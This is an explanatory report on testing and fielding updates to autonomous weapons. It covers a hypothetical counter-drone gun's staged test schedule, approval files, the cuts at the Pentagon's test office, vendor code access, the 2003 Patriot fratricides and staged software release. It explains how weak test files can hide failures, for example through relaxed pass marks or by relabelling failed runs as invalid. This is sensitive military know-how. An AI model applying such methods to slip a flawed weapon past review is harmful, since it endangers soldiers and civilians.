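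Other federal departments also have a say in US airspace defense. Singsit (2026) reported in *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* that five departments agreed in November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment.

### A schedule for an urgent update to the gun

Interim approvals let troops get the update early but use it under restrictions that testers lift as evidence comes in. Section 3 does not explicitly require every test to finish before anyone uses the new version, so a staged release seems to comply if the completed tests cover the safety functions in the conditions allowed so far.

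Suppose the enemy's new drone is so small that the gun's classifier mistakes it for a bird. Developers retrain the classifier and change nothing else. The schedule below is an illustration, not an official standard, and its times start when the retrained version is ready.

| Time | What testers check | Restrictions until the next stage passes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Only the model file has changed. Both versions label 10,000 recorded scenes, and someone examines every new error on civil aircraft or friendly drones. The unloaded gun obeys 20 stop orders and holds fire when its console link fails. | One gun only, in a narrow sector away from the flight path. Operator consent for every shot. Friendly drones keep out of the sector. Approval ends after 24 hours. |
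| One day | The gun passes all 340 simulated tests and ignores friendly drones in 2,995 simulated passes. It also ignores a friendly drone in 100 real passes while unloaded. Both versions label fresh scenes of the new drone and of friendly aircraft. | All guns, in their normal sectors. Operator consent for every shot. Friendly drones still keep out. Approval ends after seven days. |
| One week | The gun passes 16 live tests and ignores friendly drones in 600 real passes, in varied light and weather. It runs for 100 hours without a fault. An opposing team tries to fool it over several rounds. | Normal countdown in the conditions tested. Operator consent for every shot in fog, snow or anything else that testers have not tried. |

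The team can finish the first hour's work only if it has prepared its scenes and equipment beforehand. At 40 milliseconds per scene, running both versions on 10,000 scenes takes about 13 minutes, which leaves most of the hour for people to look at the errors. The 20 stop orders are a quick check that the new model hasn't slowed the computer enough to delay the stop button. They can't show that the gun almost always stops, since a gun that failed to stop 14 per cent of the time could still pass.

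If the simulator is accurate, it can provide enough passes by the end of the first day to support the limit of 1 friendly drone in 1,000. The 100 real passes show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Even if the operator catches nine out of ten wrong targets, the combined rate could be 0.3 per cent, three times the limit, so friendly drones also have to keep out of the sector. After 600 real passes, the upper bounds are 0.5 per cent without the operator and 0.05 per cent with one. Returning to the normal countdown after a week therefore still depends partly on trusting the simulator.

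The 16 live tests are the 12 that the team considers most relevant and four chosen at random. At two hours each, they take four eight-hour days. Running all 60 would take 15 days, so the team would have to run the rest later or find a second range.

Requiring the operator to approve each shot slows the gun. If approval takes ten seconds, compared with the normal five-second countdown in which the operator can object, the gun's cycle lengthens from about eight seconds to 13, and it can engage four or five drones a minute instead of seven or eight. A large swarm could then get past it. The commander might allow the normal countdown during such an attack, but only after confirming that no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

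Consent protects people only if the operator judges the target independently. An operator who sees the label "hostile drone" and a green button will probably press the button, so the console should show the camera picture and allow time to look at it. The gun must already have a tested mode that requires consent, because adding one in the same update would introduce a second hurried change. A separate safety monitor should enforce the narrow sector, so that a fault in the main software can't widen it.

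When an update changes program code, the first hour of testing needs to be different. For the "next target" feature, testers would start by comparing the two state transition matrices, because recorded scenes would not reveal the missing countdown, however many they used.

Restrictions should end only when the gun passes its tests. If a test stage is late or the gun fails it, the approval lapses and the gun goes back to the old software, unless the commander and testers agree to extend the current restrictions and record why. Without an expiry date, an approval meant for one day can quietly become permanent, especially if the enemy changes tactics and the testers have to move on to the next update.

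## Approving, releasing and monitoring the new version

When testing ends, an official decides whether troops may use the new version. The official usually has not run any of the tests and may have only an hour to read about them, so the decision depends heavily on the test team's file.

### What the approver should see

The table shows what the file might contain for the example gun after developers have retrained its classifier to recognise a small new enemy drone.

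| Part of the file | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Program 3.2 (unchanged), classifier 3.3, sector file, settings and a confidence threshold of 0.9, with a fingerprint for each file |
| What changed | Developers retrained the classifier on 12,000 images of the new drone and 40,000 older images. They changed nothing else. |
| Results for each safety function | Hold fire: limit 0.3 seconds. Slowest of 500 stops: 0.15 seconds in the original version, 0.16 in the previous one, 0.16 in this one. (The other functions follow in the same form.) |
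| Failures found | Four new errors in 1,000 scenes of civil aircraft, all involving helicopters at dusk. None led to a countdown in simulation. Not corrected. |
| Tests omitted | 44 of the 60 live tests, for lack of range time. No flights in fog or snow. |
| Remaining risk | The gun may select a friendly drone in fog or snow, so operators must approve every shot there. Accepted by (name, rank and date) until 1 March. |

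A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code. A reviewer can therefore compare fingerprints to check that the versions in the file, in the test logs and on the gun are the same.

The last row needs a person's name because "the programme accepts the risk" doesn't identify anyone who can be asked to explain the decision. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also requires a representative of the users to agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. This is sensible because the soldiers beside the gun bear much of that risk.

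If the update needs a new senior review, the Department of Defense requires more than test results. Before fielding, the three officials must verify that trained operators can readily understand the display and that adequate training is available and in use.

### Signs of a weak file

A reviewer can spot most weak files without statistical training. A file is weak if it gives only averages, because a figure such as "96 per cent accurate" can hide a growing number of errors on civil aircraft. It is also weak if it gives percentages without the number of trials.

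A reviewer who has the original test plan can easily spot relaxed pass marks. Suppose the plan gave the gun 0.3 seconds to stop, it took 0.35 seconds in the test, and the file gives the limit as 0.4 seconds. There may be a good reason for the new limit, but someone should have approved it before the test.

Tests run on a different build from the one released are harder to notice. Developers often correct a fault near the end of testing and then release the corrected version with the earlier version's results. The fingerprints in the test logs will not match those of the release. Even if the correction was tiny, the team needs to show which results still apply.

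The reviewer should also question a file that contains no failures. The tests may have been too easy, or someone may have reclassified failures as invalid runs. If 52 of 60 live tests succeeded and the other eight are listed as invalid, the gun appears to have a perfect record. But if six of those eight were real failures, it succeeded in only about 90 per cent of valid tests. The reviewer should ask for a list of every run, with the reason for each exclusion and the name of the person who decided on it.

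### Who is independent of whom

The company that wrote the update wants to deliver it, and the programme office that ordered it wants to keep to its schedule. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have operational testers who work outside the programme offices but within the same service. The Pentagon's operational test office is outside the services and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

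That outside position gives it influence. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). He doubted that the Air Force's own test centre always had enough influence to get a problem fixed.

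Anyone judging a re-test can check whether the testers are independent by asking who pays them, who writes their appraisals and whose deadline slips if the weapon fails. If the answer to all three is the programme manager, the testers are not independent. For a small weapon that the operational test office does not oversee, the service could borrow testers from another command to review the plan and the results.

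### The cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to the role set by law and place more trust in the services.

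The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also ended contractor support. The office was back up to 45 posts in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been cancelled or merged.

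GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity. Staff told GAO's auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Staff also lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Breaking Defense reports that gaps in expertise emerged in electronic warfare, which testers need to understand when they check new threat data.

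Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. He and another former official suggested that the motive was to field new systems quickly. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the office adds value but is burdensome, and that reducing its scope might make some sense.

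Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* points out that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. But with fewer people looking for faults, the absence of a confirmed case is weak reassurance. Kendall may be right that the office could do less, but it would be safer to decide which duties to drop before dismissing the people who perform them. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), by May 2026 the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

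The office's budget could be cut next. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for 2027. Congress had not passed the 2027 defence spending act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request. A law passed after the reorganisation requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, according to the Arms Control Association.

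Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. By the end of July 2026, it had removed its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, so the restriction mostly protects future ones. It also limits public scrutiny, since much of the public evidence about updates to Patriot and the F-35 comes from these reports.

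### When the vendor keeps its code or model

Even independent, well-funded testers may be unable to examine the software if the company that made it treats the code, model or training data as trade secrets.

| What the vendor withholds | What testers can't do | What they can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | Trace which functions a change affects | Repeat every test |
| Model file | Run thousands of scenes on their own computers, or attempt proofs about the model | Feed scenes into the weapon itself, which is slower |
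| Training data | Search for leaked test scenes or misleading images | Record new scenes that the vendor has never had |
| Previous version | Count negative flips on new scenes | Compare results on old scenes, if they kept the scores for each one |

These substitutes require more testing. In the earlier example, tracing the changes reduced the gun's live tests from 120 hours to 24. Without the code, the team would need all 120 hours and would still know less about where to look for side effects.

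The Department of Defense directive requires designers to choose technology and data that the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain, to a degree that suits the danger. Programmes can cite this requirement when they ask a company for access to its code, but access may be expensive to buy later if the original contract did not include it. If the company refuses to hand over its code, an independent third party could hold a copy and let testers inspect it under agreed conditions.

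NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, bars vendors from making material changes to a delivered AI system without government approval. The White House also wants to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or prevent them from using it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a ban on "kill switches".

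Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing arrangements. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) leaves out the memorandum's word "materially", which suggests that every modification needs approval, but the memorandum is the safer guide. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the memorandum's policies are expected to become contract requirements, so the exact wording may vary between contracts.

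The memorandum followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld one of those actions. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

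The rule on modifications helps testers because it should stop a vendor from changing a model between the test and its use in the field. But it doesn't entitle testers to see the code, model or data. A vendor could report only that "version 4.1 improves performance" and still receive approval. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to provide a full list of changes, the files themselves and enough time to test them.

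### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Access to the software would still not show how a crew will use it. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the Tornado's flight met the software's criteria, which were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had lost power.

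The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting tracks that looked wrong.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

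Earlier tests and exercises had revealed problems. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he wrote that operational tests had also shown that the system misclassified tracks. The Army had neither fully corrected that fault nor trained crews to expect it.

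The Defense Science Board also criticised how crews operated the system, which was largely automatic and which they had learned to trust. Such trust makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in this war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With around 60 batteries deployed, batteries could have observed friendly flights up to 2.5 million times. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong engagement each time would then lead to two or three. Two of the 11 missiles and aircraft that Patriots shot at were friendly aircraft.

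Hawley mainly argues that automation had changed the crew's job. Soldiers who had once operated the system now mostly supervised it, and they needed more expertise to recognise when it was wrong, but their training still relied heavily on routine drills. People are also bad at watching a machine for hours when it is nearly always right. Missing data links and the Tornado's silent identification equipment contributed too, so better training might not have prevented both shootdowns. Still, re-testing only the software would have missed much of the danger.

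### Testing an update with its operators

An update that improves the software can still make the weapon as a whole worse. Suppose the example gun's old version picks a wrong target in 10 of 1,000 engagements and operators stop nine of them, which leaves one unintended engagement. The new version picks a wrong target in only four of 1,000, but because it is rarely wrong, operators check it less carefully and catch only 60 per cent of its mistakes. That leaves 1.6 unintended engagements per 1,000, up from one.

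Testers can find out whether operators will stop a mistaken attack in time only by putting typical soldiers at the console with the new version. In an exercise with the gun unloaded, they can make the software label a friendly drone as hostile and record whether the operator presses stop before the countdown ends. These planted errors should be rare and come during long, quiet shifts. If every third target is wrong, the operators will expect mistakes and do much better than they would in service.

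Operators need retraining if an update changes what the display means, how long they have to decide, what a mode does or which mistakes the software tends to make. A change in the software's mistakes is easy to overlook because the console looks the same. If the retrained classifier has trouble with helicopters at dusk, operators should know that and practise with recordings of such cases.

The Department of Defense's directive requires the services to certify that operators are trained in the weapon's capabilities and to review the training periodically. It does not explicitly require them to recertify operators after an update. But a certificate earned on the old version is poor evidence that an operator can supervise a substantially different one, so a unit should receive such an update only after its operators have trained on it.

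### Releasing an update in stages

In July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its customers and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. The main program had not changed, and an automatic check had passed the file because the check contained a bug. CrowdStrike had released the file to everyone at once, and later introduced staged releases for such files. New threat data for a weapon could cause the same kind of failure.

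In a staged release, a few weapons receive the update first. The size and length of each stage should depend on the faults it is meant to reveal. If a fault appears about once in 100 hours of operation, one gun running for a day has a 21 per cent chance of showing it. Four guns running for four days each have a 98 per cent chance. At least one gun should also run continuously for as long as any gun would in service, or a fault like the Patriot clock error could go undetected.

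Each weapon should accept only signed software. The approving authority signs the release with a secret digital key, and the weapon checks the signature before installing the software. If anyone has altered a file since it was signed, the check fails. The signature should cover the model, threat data and settings as well as the program. The approving authority, not the vendor, should hold the key, so that the vendor cannot install an update by itself.

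A valid digital signature doesn't show that software is safe. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers inserted malicious code into software from the American company SolarWinds before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Testers should therefore test the final signed files.

During a staged release, the force has more than one version in service, which can be dangerous if weapons share information. Suppose an updated gun labels a small object as a hostile drone and passes that label to a gun running the old version, which would have labelled the object a bird. If the second gun accepts the label without checking, it can fire at something that its own tested software would have ignored. Testers therefore need to try the versions together. The number of mixed pairs to test rises from one with two versions to ten with five, so commanders should finish one release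 before they start another. Operators who move between guns also need to see which version they are using.

### Going back to the old version

A programme should be able to reinstall the old version quickly and should practise doing so before the release. The new version may have converted stored data into a form the old one can't read. Secure systems also often refuse older software, because an attacker could reinstall a version with a known weakness. The approving authority then needs a special signature to allow the reinstallation.

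The old version may be unsafe too. If developers issued the update because an enemy had learned to make the gun fire at friendly drones, going back to the old version restores that danger. Commanders may have to choose between a new version with a suspected fault and an old one with a known fault. It may then be best to require operator consent for each shot or switch the gun off. The release plan should name the safest choice for each likely problem, because the people on duty will have little time to work it out.

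Old test results also become less relevant with time. If the new version has been in service for six months, the old one has never faced the enemy's latest countermeasures, and some operators may have trained only on the new one. A quick check of the safety functions and a briefing for the crew are worthwhile even in an emergency.

### What to record and when to stop

To find out why the gun fired, an investigator needs the exact software version, the sensor data, the label and confidence score, the operating states with their times, and a record of what the display showed and what the operator did. The draft Senate bill would require autonomous weapons to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association. The existing directive makes the operational test office responsible for setting standards for data collection after fielding.

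The gun should also record encounters in which it did not fire. Without those records, nobody can calculate an error rate or notice if it almost fired at a helicopter. Recording is harder for a loitering munition because the attack destroys its recorder. It has to transmit the most important data beforehand, and jamming may prevent that.

The team should decide before release what will stop the use of the new version. For the gun, use should stop if it fires even once outside its sector, fires without a countdown, selects a civilian aircraft as a target, or has a software fingerprint that doesn't match the approved version. Any operator should be able to switch the gun to hold fire without asking permission.

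Other signals are meaningful only in aggregate. Suppose operators used to stop 2 countdowns in 100, and with the new version they stop 7 of the first 100. If the underlying rate were still 2 per cent, they would stop 7 or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The commander should then require consent for every shot while the team investigates. More frequent interventions by the safety monitor are a similar warning, even if the monitor prevented harm each time.

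### Why few reported failures prove little

A low number of reported failures may only mean that the weapon has had few chances to fail. A gun that has encountered 30 friendly drones without selecting one as a target could still select almost one in ten.

Many failures go unreported. The crew may never learn what they shot down, or they may fear punishment. If people recognise and report one in five unintended engagements, there is about an 11 per cent chance that ten such engagements would produce no reports. An update can also reduce reporting by making failures harder to see, for example by removing a warning from the display.

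The incident repository in the draft Senate bill could help because it would include near misses, which are more common than accidents and can reveal a problem before anyone dies. Several programmes may also use the same software library, so a report from one could warn the others.

Even if every entry in the incident log named the software version, investigators would need to know how many hours each version had run to compare their incident rates. If the old version had three incidents in 1,000 hours and the new one had six in 3,000, the rate fell by a third even though the number of incidents doubled.

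The repository would also depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American civil aviation has encouraged such reports by having NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, collect them confidentially. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A military version could similarly protect people who report honest mistakes, while still letting investigators pursue crimes and deliberate misconduct.
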